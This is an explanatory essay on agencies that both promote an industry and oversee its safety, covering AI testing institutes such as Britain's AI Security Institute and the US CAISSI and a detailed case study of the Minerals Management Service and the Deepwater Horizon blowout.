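# Separating Promotion from Safety Oversight in Agencies That Regulate AI

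## What does it mean for one agency to promote an industry and police its safety?

Governments want dangerous industries to be safe and usually want them to grow, and they often give both tasks to one agency. In 1954, as Hogue recounts in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (2010), the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had worked mostly for the military, to bring private companies into nuclear power and to regulate them to protect public health. In 1958 Congress told the new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to develop air commerce and make it safe. The best-known case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased American seabed to oil companies, collected the proceeds and inspected the rigs until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Several of the public bodies that now test advanced AI systems for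 dangers are also charged with helping the national AI industry, or sit inside a ministry that is.

An agency has a **dual mandate** if it has a legal or official duty both to promote an industry, or earn money from it, and to oversee its safety. The duty need not come from a statute, since some agencies, such as MMS, were given their tasks by a minister's order. Benefiting an industry is not enough to create a dual mandate, because nearly all safety work does so as a side effect. People fly more, for example, when planes do not crash. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for Britain's AI testing body, ministers predicted that safer systems would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in the country, but a regulator with only a safety mandate could hope for the same side effect. A rough test for a dual mandate is whether officials would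 have failed at part of their job if the industry did not grow.

### The forms promotion takes

An agency's role in promoting an industry is most explicit when the law instructs it to grow that industry. The FAA had such an instruction until 1996, when Congress removed the language about promoting aviation from the law after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'*.

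An agency that controls public land or seabed promotes the oil industry by opening those areas to drilling. It estimates how much oil lies under each tract, schedules lease sales and awards the leases. Collecting oil revenue is less neutral than ordinary tax collection. Carrigan points out in *Structured to Fail*, a book on American agencies with several missions, that the sum depends largely on how much oil and gas companies produce, and a well that an inspector has shut produces none. In the years before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected an average of more than $13 billion a year, by its own account.

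In AI, promotion mostly means beating other countries and looking after domestic firms, rather than leasing out a public resource such as the seabed. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is officially assigned both tasks. The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure US dominance of international standards. It is also to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The companies are therefore its customers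 as well as the makers of the products it tests. This customer relationship is the easiest form of promotion to overlook, because any tester needs some cooperation from the firm whose product it tests.

### Mission, interest and capture

Suppose an island state has a Ferry Office that sells licences for ferry routes and inspects the ferries. The finance ministry expects four new routes by June, but inspecting the ferries properly would take until August. Whatever the director decides, the office will do one of its jobs badly. This is a **conflict of mission**, a clash between the goals a government has given an organisation, and it would exist even if every employee were honest.

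Now suppose that one of the inspectors passes a cracked hull because the ferry company has hinted at a well-paid job next year. This is a **conflict of interest**, a clash between an individual official's private gain and public duty. It does not depend on the office also issuing licences, since the same thing could happen in an office that only inspected hulls.

**Regulatory capture** is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Even if the Ferry Office paid its inspectors well and no longer sold licences, over fifteen years it could still come to copy its hull rules from the operators' manuals, hear only from operators, and settle every doubtful case in their favour. This could happen without anyone taking a bribe or having orders to sell routes.

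In the argument over MMS after the spill, people used "conflict of interest" for both the corrupt inspector and the overloaded director. Hogue, writing for the Congressional Research Service, separated the two in a footnote. The ethical lapses at MMS involved particular employees, offices and processes, whereas a conflict of mission might shape a whole agency's direction, priorities and culture. The distinction matters because, as Hogue added, the two problems might need different remedies. A ban on gifts deals with the inspector but doesn't relieve the director. Splitting the office does, but the ferry company can still offer the inspector a job.

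Skipped inspections and lenient rulings found after an accident could result from a conflict of mission, bribery, or capture. These problems may also reinforce one another, a possibility Hogue acknowledged in the case of MMS. A record of lax oversight is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the mandate was at fault.

### A ladder of structural separation

The usual remedy for a conflict of mission is **structural separation**, which means placing promotion and safety oversight in different organisations. Separation comes in degrees, and the ladder below orders the arrangements by how high in government a disagreement must go before one person can settle it. Hogue describes the offshore examples and Carrigan the nuclear ones.

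| Rung | Arrangement | Who settles a clash between the two jobs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two offices in one agency | The head of the agency | A House bill of June 2010 to rebuild MMS with separate offices for leasing, inspection and revenue |
| 2 | Two bureaus under one official | That official, who ranks below the minister | The offshore leasing and safety bureaus that succeeded MMS in 2011, both under the same assistant secretary |
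| 3 | Two bureaus under different officials | The minister or cabinet secretary | Offshore royalty collection, which moved to another assistant secretary in October 2010 |
| 4 | Two departments | The head of government or the cabinet | Japan's plan of August 2011 to move nuclear safety from the economy ministry to the environment ministry |
| 5 | A safety body independent by statute | By design, nobody in the executive | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created when it broke up the AEC in 1974 |

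Greater separation between promotion and safety makes decisions more visible. Hogue observed that a question one director used to settle in private may now go to an assistant secretary, with more people involved and more views considered. Each unit also focuses more on its own mission. The drawback is **coordination cost**, the loss of information, time and consistency when linked tasks sit in different organisations. More officials have to sign, and each side understands less of the other's work. Hogue expected staff to respond by setting up joint working groups for routine decisions, which would restore some speed but lose some of the visibility that the split was meant to provide.

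The ladder is cruder than it looks. Independence is different from separation, since the AEC was an independent agency and still held both jobs for twenty years. The fifth rung requires a safety body that is free of both the executive and the promotional work. An agency can also be independent while sitting inside a department, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does in the Department of Energy. Independence is a matter of degree, and it changes slowly. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* scores utility regulators in its member countries from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023.

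The other complication is that a government can easily move an agency back down. The Secretary of the Interior can reorganise much of the department by **secretarial order**, an instruction that needs no vote of Congress and can be reversed by a successor. Even a statute may not protect an office's independence. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee to oversee reform of how the Interior Department managed money and land it held for American Indians, but the law left the secretary free to reorganise around the office. In 1999 the secretary placed a deputy, whom the secretary would appoint, between the trustee and most of the trustee's staff. The trustee resigned several days later, reportedly because the order had taken away the independence that the law guaranteed. Congress can restrict this power, as it did in the Energy Department, where the secretary may reorganise most of the department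 but not the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons programme.

Lawmakers can also remove one duty from an agency without splitting it, as Congress did with the FAA. Or they can keep both duties and protect the weaker one. When Congress moved the Coast Guard into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it forbade the secretary to substantially reduce the service's older missions, including marine safety and search and rescue.

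### What an overseer can do

Where a safety body sits says nothing about its powers, which come in roughly four strengths.

- **Publishing tests.** The agency measures a product and tells the public what it found. It changes behaviour only if buyers, journalists or legislators react.
- **Advising.** The agency writes guidance that companies may follow or ignore. CAISSI, for instance, has NIST draft guidance out for public comment until February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user.
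- **Setting rules.** The agency writes standards that bind.
- **Stopping or fining.** The agency can halt an activity or make a company pay. The order that broke up MMS gave the new offshore safety bureau the authority to inspect, summon witnesses, levy penalties, and suspend or cancel operations.

One agency can hold several roles at once. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the damage, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI companies, by contrast, submit to federal testing voluntarily.

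How separate a safety regulator is from industry promotion doesn't determine how much power it has. An agency that sells drilling leases may also be able to shut down a rig, while a fully independent body may have no power except to publish. Moving that body further from its industry would do little for safety, but giving it the power to fine might do a good deal.

### Government AI institutes

A government AI institute is a state body of technical specialists whose main work is testing advanced AI systems. It checks whether a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology, for example, and whether users can talk it past its safeguards. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as governmental, technical,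 devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and without regulatory powers. The British government argued that the state should do this testing because companies' own tests follow no common standard, outsiders cannot verify them, and only governments have the sensitive knowledge that national-security tests require. But it wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. According to Araujo and colleagues, the institutes lack regulatory powers for practical reasons. Such powers bring procedure and political fights, while a small expert body without them can move quickly and keep up with the technology. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it does much of what an institute does and also enforces the EU's AI law.

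An institute that cannot compel companies to submit their models for testing depends on their cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government gave its current name in February 2025, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their release. Yet *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that, as of early 2026, Parliament had passed no law making such evaluations mandatory. Araujo and colleagues suspect that being part of the state helped the institutes gain access, because companies that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes close work with the leading companies as necessary for access to their models, but also as a source of capture risk that weakens the willingness to enforce rules more strictly. An institute would face the same risk even if it had no duty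 to promote the industry.

Many AI safety institutes do operate close to government efforts to promote the industry. The first three all went into ministries responsible for the economy or technology: science and technology in Britain, commerce in the United States, and in Japan the economy ministry, which had housed the nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima disaster. Britain's institute began with only limited separation between promotion and safety. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the new body took over safety research and testing from an earlier taskforce, while the parent department remained responsible for finding new public-sector uses of AI and strengthening national capability.

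In an agency that has no power to stop anything, a promotional duty could do harm mainly by influencing which models the staff test, how hard they push them, and whether anybody outside gets to read the results. That failure is harder to notice than a skipped rig inspection. It could matter more if governments build the system that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, in which a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. A softened test could then lead the regulator to permit a release it should have refused.

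None of this settles whether a dual mandate is a mistake. Carrigan compared a large set of US agencies and found that "multiple-purpose regulators", which combine regulation with other important work, generally perform worse than agencies that only regulate or that have no significant regulatory job. Carrigan also found that keeping conflicting goals in one agency can still work better than dividing them, partly because the tasks involved may depend on each other. So a combined agency can perform worse than its peers and still better than the two agencies that would replace it. The remaining questions are when combining the two jobs weakens safety and whether separating them helps.

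## How did the US offshore drilling regulator come to hold both jobs?

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in January 1982 because oil companies were underpaying the government for what they pumped from public and American Indian land, and thieves were stealing some of the oil. The new agency also took over responsibility for the safety of offshore rigs as part of a wider transfer.

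The two jobs were partly combined before MMS existed. In 1953 Congress put the Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed beyond state waters, under federal control and let the Interior Department lease it. *The History of Offshore Oil and Gas in the United States*, written by staff of the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes how the department divided the work in 1954. The Bureau of Land Management held the lease sales, while the Conservation Division of the US Geological Survey both supervised operations and collected the revenue. A single sale in March 1962 brought in $445 million in up-front payments. John Rankin, who ran the New Orleans leasing office, recalled that it then began to get "daily attention, rather than only on sale day".

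### A merger to recover lost royalties

A royalty is the share of production that a company owes the owner of the land. The Geological Survey collected about $1.2 billion in oil and gas royalties in 1977. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas Royalty Collections* (1979) that the Survey's poor records had lost the government millions more. GAO reported in *Problems Confronting the Geological Survey in Collecting Oil and Gas Royalties* (1981) that matters had become worse. The Survey still took the companies' figures on trust, did not routinely audit lease accounts, and inspected too few leases to deter theft. GAO thought that hundreds of millions of dollars a year might be going uncollected. Royalties were also growing because the government had lifted price controls on oil in January 1981. GAO expected them to exceed $6 billion in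 fiscal 1982 and perhaps reach $22 billion by 1990.

In *Geological Survey's Efforts To Correct Its Longstanding Financial Management Problems*, GAO blamed the Survey for giving royalty collection too low a priority. Revenue collection suffered at this scientific agency, so the job that earns money does not always crowd out an agency's other work.

Interior Secretary James Watt appointed a commission in July 1981 to look into the losses. According to GAO, it made more than 60 recommendations, including one to move royalty management from the Survey to a separate entity under the secretary. Watt signed the order creating MMS two days before the commission's report came out. According to the Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, he went further than the commission advised by having the same agency lease tracts and regulate the industry. Hogue describes the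 commission's advice more broadly, as a call to gather leasing-related work into one new agency, so it is not certain how far Watt exceeded it. The commission did not, in either account, ask for the royalty collectors to take over rig safety.

The transfer was hurried. William Bettenberg, an early director of MMS, told the Post that he left the office one Friday and returned on Monday to learn that Watt was giving the agency oversight of offshore drilling. A May 1982 amendment to Watt's order gave MMS the whole Conservation Division, the Bureau of Land Management's offshore work, the scheduling of lease sales, and the modelling of where spilled oil would drift.

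The House Appropriations Committee welcomed the merger. It wrote that dividing the work between the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had "often caused problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars", and it had real examples of these coordination problems. It also expected one agency to be easier to supervise than two. The committee promised to check that the public got "maximum protection of their resources, including a proper return on their ownership". In the passage that Hogue quotes, it showed no concern that an agency responsible for those returns might regulate the rigs too leniently.

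Watt also wanted to lease far more seabed. *History of the Gulf of Mexico Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (Priest, Hewett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the department switched from offering selected tracts that companies had nominated to offering entire planning areas at once. Watt's five-year programme of July 1982 covered nearly a billion acres. Bigger sales meant less competition for each tract, and critics objected that the public would be paid too little. A task force that Watt appointed answered that fair market value did not mean maximum revenue. A federal appeals court took much the same view in 1983, noting that Watt had raised the minimum bid from $25 to $150 an acre. MMS's missions therefore conflicted from the beginning, because leasing quickly could cost the Treasury money as well as put pressure on safety.

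The programme provoked opposition from the coastal states, and Congress responded by forbidding the department to spend money on leasing in one area after another. The first ban, in December 1981, covered 736,000 acres off California, and by 1990 nearly all of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts were off limits. MMS closed its Atlantic office, and its offshore work was now mostly in the Gulf of Mexico, where many of its inspectors had grown up among oil workers and had themselves worked on the platforms.

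### Leasing and safety in one division

By March 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had about 1,700 employees and an annual budget of $348.3 million. It collected more than $13 billion a year in revenue, about 37 times its budget. It had two operating divisions. Offshore Energy and Minerals Management ran the leasing programme, approved drilling, inspected facilities and was responsible for protecting the marine environment. Minerals Revenue Management collected and audited payments from leases offshore and on land. The offshore division had about 900 people, two-thirds of them working on the Gulf, according to *Case Study* (Mulligan, 2011), a teaching case on MMS published at the University of Vermont.

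MMS therefore separated safety from revenue collection, but not from leasing. Leasing and safety did not even have separate offices, the lowest rung on the ladder of structural separation. In the Gulf region, the lead engineer made the final decision on drilling plans, and environmental scientists who objected had to persuade that engineer or the regional director.

The Secretary of the Interior chose the director of MMS, a political appointee, without a Senate vote. The heads of the Bureau of Land Management and the surface mining office reported to the same assistant secretary as the MMS director, but the president had to nominate them and the Senate had to confirm them. MMS also had no founding statute. Ken Salazar, who became secretary in 2009, told senators after the spill that an agency that large should not exist "by fiat of a secretarial order".

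Mulligan reports that every director over at least the previous 15 years had admitted that revenue took up most of their time. Chris Oynes, who had been regional director in the Gulf before taking over the offshore division in 2007, said it was "almost a given" that a director knew nothing about drilling. Officials such as Oynes wore bright red blazers to preside over lease auctions. One auction in 1997 raised $824 million, and the next year Oynes received a presidential award for distinguished service. After a record $3.7 billion sale in March 2008, Secretary Dirk Kempthorne told reporters that MMS had "won the championship".

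Concern for revenue sometimes made the agency a tougher enforcer. When Oynes learned that Shell was burning off natural gas because it cost too much to bring ashore, he started a federal prosecution that won $49 million. But that offence had cost the government royalties. Concern for revenue gave the agency less reason to act on a badly maintained safety valve, which costs the Treasury nothing until it fails.

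### More wells and almost the same number of inspectors

In the quarter-century before the spill, the offshore industry moved into water so deep that divers could not reach the wellheads. *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, has the most detailed figures on how MMS kept up. The staff wrote it for a hearing on regulators' role in the disaster, and they criticise both the Bush and Obama administrations, but Bush's more harshly. The budget figures in the last row of the table below are Mulligan's.

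| Measure | Early years of MMS | Around the time of the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Producing Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water | 65 (1985) | 602 (2009) |
| Share of offshore oil from those depths | 6% (1985) | 80% (2009) |
| MMS inspectors | 55 (1985) | About 60 in the Gulf (2010) |
| Money from Congress for the offshore division | Nearly $250 million (1982) | Less than $180 million (2010) |

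The 60 or so inspectors in the Gulf had to cover nearly 4,000 facilities, or about 65 each. MMS aimed to inspect every facility at least once a year and each drilling rig once a month while it was drilling. Mulligan counted five inspectors for 23 facilities in the Pacific region.

To get through the list, managers preferred to send inspectors out alone. The inspectors thought pairs would be more thorough and harder for a company to talk out of a citation. In a survey, nearly half said they had not had enough training, and some said they relied on industry representatives to explain new equipment. MMS had no certification programme for inspectors, although the Bureau of Land Management had one for its onshore oil well inspectors. The best staff could double or triple their pay by moving to an oil company, and Oynes lost a deputy, a chief of staff and two regional supervisors that way.

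The dual mandate may not explain all of this. Congress set the budget, and an agency with no leases to sell would have had to ask the same appropriators for money. In February 2010 the department requested $900,000 for six more inspectors. But that was a small request after the number of deepwater wells had grown ninefold in 25 years, and directors focused on revenue may not have been inclined to ask for more.

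### Incentives to drill

Deepwater drilling is expensive, and the government encouraged it by giving up some of its royalties. In 1995 Congress exempted set volumes of oil and gas from royalties on deepwater leases. In 2002 an MMS rule let companies apply for more relief if the standard amount was not enough. Another rule, in 2004, cut royalties on gas from deep wells in shallow water. MMS said the 2004 rule carried out part of its responsibility "to promote environmentally sound production of our Nation's energy resources".

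In May 2001 a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney praised the "impressive environmental record" of offshore drilling, called for economic incentives, and complained of permitting delays. President George W. Bush then ordered agencies to speed up energy projects and to state in writing any harm that a significant regulatory action would do to energy supply. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had supplied draft language for the second of these orders. The orders applied to agencies generally, so a separate safety regulator would have faced the same pressure. Carrigan finds in *Reform in Real Time* that politicians and the public had been shifting towards production, and away from safety and the environment, for a long time before the spill. On that view MMS did roughly what the country wanted. Its conflicting missions may still have mattered, because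 they left nobody in the government whose only job was to argue for safety and environmental protection offshore.

### Safety rules left to the industry

MMS could make binding rules but often chose to rely on the industry's judgement. The House committee's best-documented example concerns the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that is meant to close a well if oil and gas surge upwards. As a last resort, a pair of blades called the blind shear ram cuts through the drill pipe and seals the hole. A report for MMS in July 2001 concluded that every preventer used in deepwater drilling should have two blind shear rams. Another, in December 2002, painted a "grim picture" of the chances that the blades would work in an emergency.

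MMS was rewriting its drilling rules at the time, and the version it finished in February 2003 did not require a second ram. It asked companies to show in their permit applications that the ram they had could cut the pipe. Frank Patton, the drilling engineer for MMS's New Orleans district, later testified that nobody had told him to look for that information. In March 2003 MMS received a third report, which raised doubts about the backup systems meant to trigger the blades, and it changed nothing in response.

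MMS also deferred to the industry on the cement that seals the gap between a well's steel casing and the rock. In 2000, under President Clinton, MMS observed that its rules did not tell companies how to cement a well, and that many wells had pressure building up in the casing. It asked for comments on better practices. The Offshore Operators Committee, which represented 70 companies, replied that it would support guidance but oppose detailed requirements. The final rule, issued in 2003, contained none. MMS joined an American Petroleum Institute committee that was writing industry guidelines, and said it would consider regulating once the committee had finished.

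This approach can be defended on the grounds that companies knew more about deepwater wells than MMS did, and detailed rules written by a less knowledgeable regulator can entrench bad practice. But an agency that sets only goals has to check that companies have systems for meeting them. In June 2009 MMS proposed requiring such systems. Each company would have to analyse a facility's hazards and reassess the risks whenever it changed equipment, procedures or personnel. The Offshore Operators Committee and the American Petroleum Institute objected that voluntary programmes worked best. MMS still had not finished the rule in July 2010.

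From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The presidential commission on the spill, which published its *Final Report* in 2011, thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason, as Weaver notes in a law review article. But the comparison covers only worker deaths, and a country with a poor record on everyday accidents isn't necessarily more prone to a large blowout.

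### Environmental reviews

US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. MMS mostly did this for many decisions at once. In April 2007 it published one impact statement for 11 planned lease sales in the Gulf, estimating that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels and describing blowouts as rare and short. For individual wells it relied on "categorical exclusions", exemptions meant for minor actions that an agency can safely assume will do no significant harm. In April 2009 it used one to approve BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon later exploded.

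In the plan, BP estimated the worst possible spill from the well at 162,000 gallons a day and certified that it could respond to it. But the plan had no blowout scenario, the section in which a company estimates how fast and for how long oil might escape and the total that would be lost. Since 2003 MMS had excused Gulf operators from writing one, except those in a few categories. In 2000 its Gulf office had told companies that the models used to forecast where spilled oil would go "are not adequate to predict the behavior of spills in deepwater" and promised to require a better one. In 2006 it told them to keep using the old one. The Denver Post (2010) found that MMS had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf of Mexico.

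Volume explains some of this. MMS issued around 1,000 drilling permits a year, the law gave it 30 days to process an application, and no president or Congress had tried to fund a separate study for each. Yet the Gulf office typically used only half of its 30 days. Managers there reportedly altered scientists' findings to get plans approved faster. Several scientists complained that their performance ratings depended partly on meeting deadlines for leasing and development approvals. Hammond Eve, who supervised leasing and environmental work in the Gulf until 2004, called the office's leaders "pro-industry to the point of being blind" to the possible damage. Mulligan got these accounts from people who had lost internal arguments. Even so, the ratings are the closest thing in the record to a pure conflict of mission, because they gave an honest scientist a personal reason to finish quickly.

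*Through Another's Eyes* (Doremus, 2022) provides the best evidence against blaming the dual mandate for the weak reviews. Agencies with environmental missions examined MMS's analysis several times and also missed its flaws. In 2007, for instance, the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had no leases to sell, agreed with MMS that drilling posed a "low" risk to critical habitat. The Service may have trusted MMS's figures too readily, but a separate safety body that took its figures from the leasing agency could make the same mistake.

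### The inspector general's two reports

MMS was notorious before the spill mainly because of its revenue division. Under a programme called royalty-in-kind, companies could pay what they owed in oil or gas instead of cash, which MMS staff in Lakewood, Colorado, then sold on the open market. In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the programme's staff had socialised with and taken gifts from oil company employees they did official business with. Some had used illegal drugs with industry employees or had sex with them. The inspector general described a "culture lacking acceptance of government ethical standards". The director of MMS answered that a few people among 1,700 did not amount to a culture. Salazar announced the end of the programme a year later.

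That report, which critics often cited after the spill, is weak evidence about safety oversight because none of the people in it inspected rigs. They were civil servants whom the programme had turned into oil traders. Their work required close contact with the industry, and they would have faced the same temptations in an agency that only collected revenue.

The second report, dated 31 March 2010, covered the offshore division's district office at Lake Charles, Louisiana, where, before 2007, "a culture of accepting gifts from oil and gas companies was prevalent". According to Mulligan, one Gulf inspector had flown to a college football game on a company's private jet, and another admitted to being under the influence of crystal methamphetamine during an inspection. A few inspectors had also reportedly let companies fill in the inspection forms in pencil, which the inspectors would then trace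 over in pen. Larry Williamson, the district manager, said of the staff and their neighbours, "Obviously, we're all oil industry".

One MMS inspector's case closely resembled that of the ferry inspector with the cracked hull. He found several violations at a company's facilities, then inspected the facilities four more times while negotiating for a job with the company and found none. He later went to work there. This was relevant to safety, but it was a conflict of interest. The inspector general found that violations by MMS staff fell sharply after 2007, once the agency had disciplined some offenders and introduced new training.

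### The reform that Congress considered first

Before the spill, the leading proposals for MMS would have kept its jobs together or added to them. In September 2009 Nick Rahall, who chaired the House Committee on Natural Resources, introduced a bill to move nearly all of MMS's work into a new leasing office, along with the Bureau of Land Management's onshore oil and gas programme. Rahall argued that having one agency lease the land and another collect the money was inefficient and needlessly complex, and might be costing the public millions in lost royalties. Salazar told Rahall's committee that he wanted a "less siloed approach" to leasing and royalties. A bill from Representative Darrell Issa the following month would have moved MMS out of the Interior Department with all its functions intact.

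The appropriators had made much the same complaints in 1982, and the complaints were still about money. The House passed Rahall's bill in July 2010, but by then the Deepwater Horizon had sunk and members had rewritten the bill to divide leasing, safety and revenue among three bodies.

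## Did the combined mandate cause the Deepwater Horizon disaster?

The combined mandate probably weakened federal oversight of deepwater drilling, but nobody has shown that a regulator responsible only for safety would have prevented the explosion. The case for blaming the mandate is stronger for some of MMS's failures than for others, and stronger for the conflict between safety and leasing than for the conflict between safety and revenue.

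### The blowout

BP ran the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and rented the Deepwater Horizon rig from Transocean for about $533,000 a day. By 20 April 2010 the crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that BP could come back later to produce the oil, a step called temporary abandonment. A column of heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater and would then depend on the cement that Halliburton, another contractor, had pumped to the bottom of the well.

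The cement had not sealed the well. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, BP's plan called for a small volume of cement, and some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the mixture was unstable.

The crew had a chance to discover the leak. In a negative pressure test, workers lower the pressure inside a well and watch whether anything pushes in from outside. On the Deepwater Horizon, the pressure in the drill pipe did not stay down and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch because oil and gas were getting in. An experienced Transocean crew member attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted this explanation without calling the office on shore or asking either of the two BP engineers visiting the rig that day. Everyone who later discussed the effect with the investigators agreed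 that it does not exist. The National Academies traced the accident to the decision to continue despite these readings.

The crew then pumped out mud and missed further warnings during the last hour. When they finally activated the blowout preventer, gas was already above it and rising towards the rig. The explosions killed 11 men, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in mid-July. The chief counsel's team concluded that the men would have died whether or not the preventer worked. A working preventer could still have limited the spill, so whether the combined mandate caused the explosion is a separate question from whether it caused the spill.

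By the time of the accident, the well was at least 38 days behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. The investigators listed nine company decisions that had raised the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven of the nine saved time. MMS had approved one of them.

### MMS's decisions on the well

The only risky choice that MMS approved was the depth of a cement plug. On 16 April BP asked to set it 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules allowed no more than 1,000. The crew would first have to remove the mud down to that depth, leaving less weight to hold back the oil. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved the request admitted to having no training in the equipment BP cited to justify it. Nobody at MMS considered whether the well would be safe with only one barrier while the crew removed the mud.

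MMS had been just as quick to approve BP's other late changes. BP planned to pump 60 barrels of cement for the final section of pipe, but three applications it made on 14 and 15 April gave the volume as 26. MMS approved all three, even though 26 barrels would have fallen far short of its own minimum.

There is little sign that leasing or revenue was the reason MMS approved BP's applications, though the agency appears to have been in a hurry to get oil flowing. BP already held the lease, and a day's delay would have cost the company half a million dollars and the government almost nothing. The New Orleans district office had one engineer to review several hundred permits a year. Some MMS staff noticed risks in the well's design but kept quiet. They told the chief counsel's team that their job was to check compliance with specific rules, and one feared being blamed if a design he recommended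 went wrong. A pure safety agency with the same engineer and the same rules would probably have approved the same applications.

The rules themselves were a bigger problem. MMS did not require a negative pressure test on any well, but BP told MMS it would do one and did, so the missing requirement mattered less than it seems. After the spill, the government began requiring companies to submit their test procedure and pass criteria in advance. That rule might have helped more, because the supervisors would have had a written standard to compare with the 1,400 pounds of pressure.

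A better rule on cement might have prevented the explosion. Halliburton used foamed cement, which contains gas bubbles, but MMS did not require BP to report this or any tests of the mixture. The one cement rule that MMS staff routinely enforced required the cement to reach at least 500 feet above the oil and gas. BP's applications left out the depth of the highest oil or gas layer, so a reviewer could hardly check compliance. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the commission's view that federal standards were inadequate because they relied on the American Petroleum Institute's, and that this showed in the decisions that led to the blowout.

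If the combined mandate contributed to the 11 deaths, the most plausible way is that it kept MMS from writing a tougher cement rule, but this is conjecture. A separate regulator might have written one, because MMS had years to act and chose to wait for an industry committee. However, a separate regulator would have faced the same lobbying, and it would have known just as little about deepwater wells unless Congress paid for more expertise.

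MMS's oversight of the blowout preventer was also poor. Its rules required companies to take the device apart and inspect it every three to five years. According to an April 2010 assessment, major parts of the one on the Deepwater Horizon had last been certified in December 2000. BP's own audit had found overdue parts in September 2009. MMS inspectors visited the rig on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, and did not mention the problem. Perhaps this was because their checklist left out the requirement, a mistake that an agency with no leases to sell could also make.

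MMS also let BP test parts of the preventer at lower pressures than the rules normally required, a common practice in the industry. But the agency did not always put drilling first. In March 2010, it refused to let BP postpone a scheduled test, although a delay would have let the crew move on to the next section of the well. MMS's earlier decision not to require a second set of cutting blades may have mattered more, but it bears on the size of the spill, since the gas had already passed the preventer.

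A regulator without leasing duties would have been most likely to act differently on BP's spill response plan, which affected how ready BP was for the spill but played no part in the explosion. MMS had not asked BP for a blowout scenario, and a realistic one would have made lease sales harder to defend. A pure safety agency would not have had that reason not to ask for one. However, the Fish and Wildlife Service didn't have that reason either, and it had agreed with MMS that the risk was low.

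### The National Commission's case against the mandate

The commission based its case on the agency's incentives over three decades. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling," it wrote (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). This incentive conflicted with the agency's duty to protect workers and the sea. Deepwater wells then brought in more and more money, and were also more dangerous. The government took the money without hiring enough engineers or updating its rules, so by 2010 MMS lacked the expertise to question what BP was doing.

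Most of these steps are well documented. MMS earned more from deep water, its rules fell behind, and it lacked petroleum engineers. The claim that the agency neglected safety because of its interest in drilling is the weak step. Small budgets and a determined industry could have produced the same neglect, and the commission blamed those as well. Grossman (2011) quotes the commission's finding that attempts to increase oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted". The commission also wrote that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone", in a passage reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

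The chief counsel's team found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS, including the notorious scandals over gifts, drugs and jobs, had any role in the blowout. If the agency's structure was at fault, the problem was its conflicting missions rather than conflicts of interest.

### Carrigan's reply

Carrigan gives the most thorough defence of MMS's structure in *Structured to Fail*, which uses the agency as its main case study. Carrigan accepts that MMS may have been a weak regulator but doubts that its duty to collect revenue was the cause.

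The revenue division and the offshore division had little to do with each other. In September 2008, 69% of MMS's engineering and investigation staff worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado, where the revenue division had its main office. Of the accounting and budget staff, 56% worked in Colorado and less than 1% in Louisiana. The two divisions' computer systems were not fully linked. Government auditors found in 2008 that when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the staff who checked royalties. If the offshore staff had been bending safety rules to raise revenue, they would presumably have passed on the figures needed to collect it. The worst misconduct, in the royalty-in-kind programme, also took place in the revenue division.

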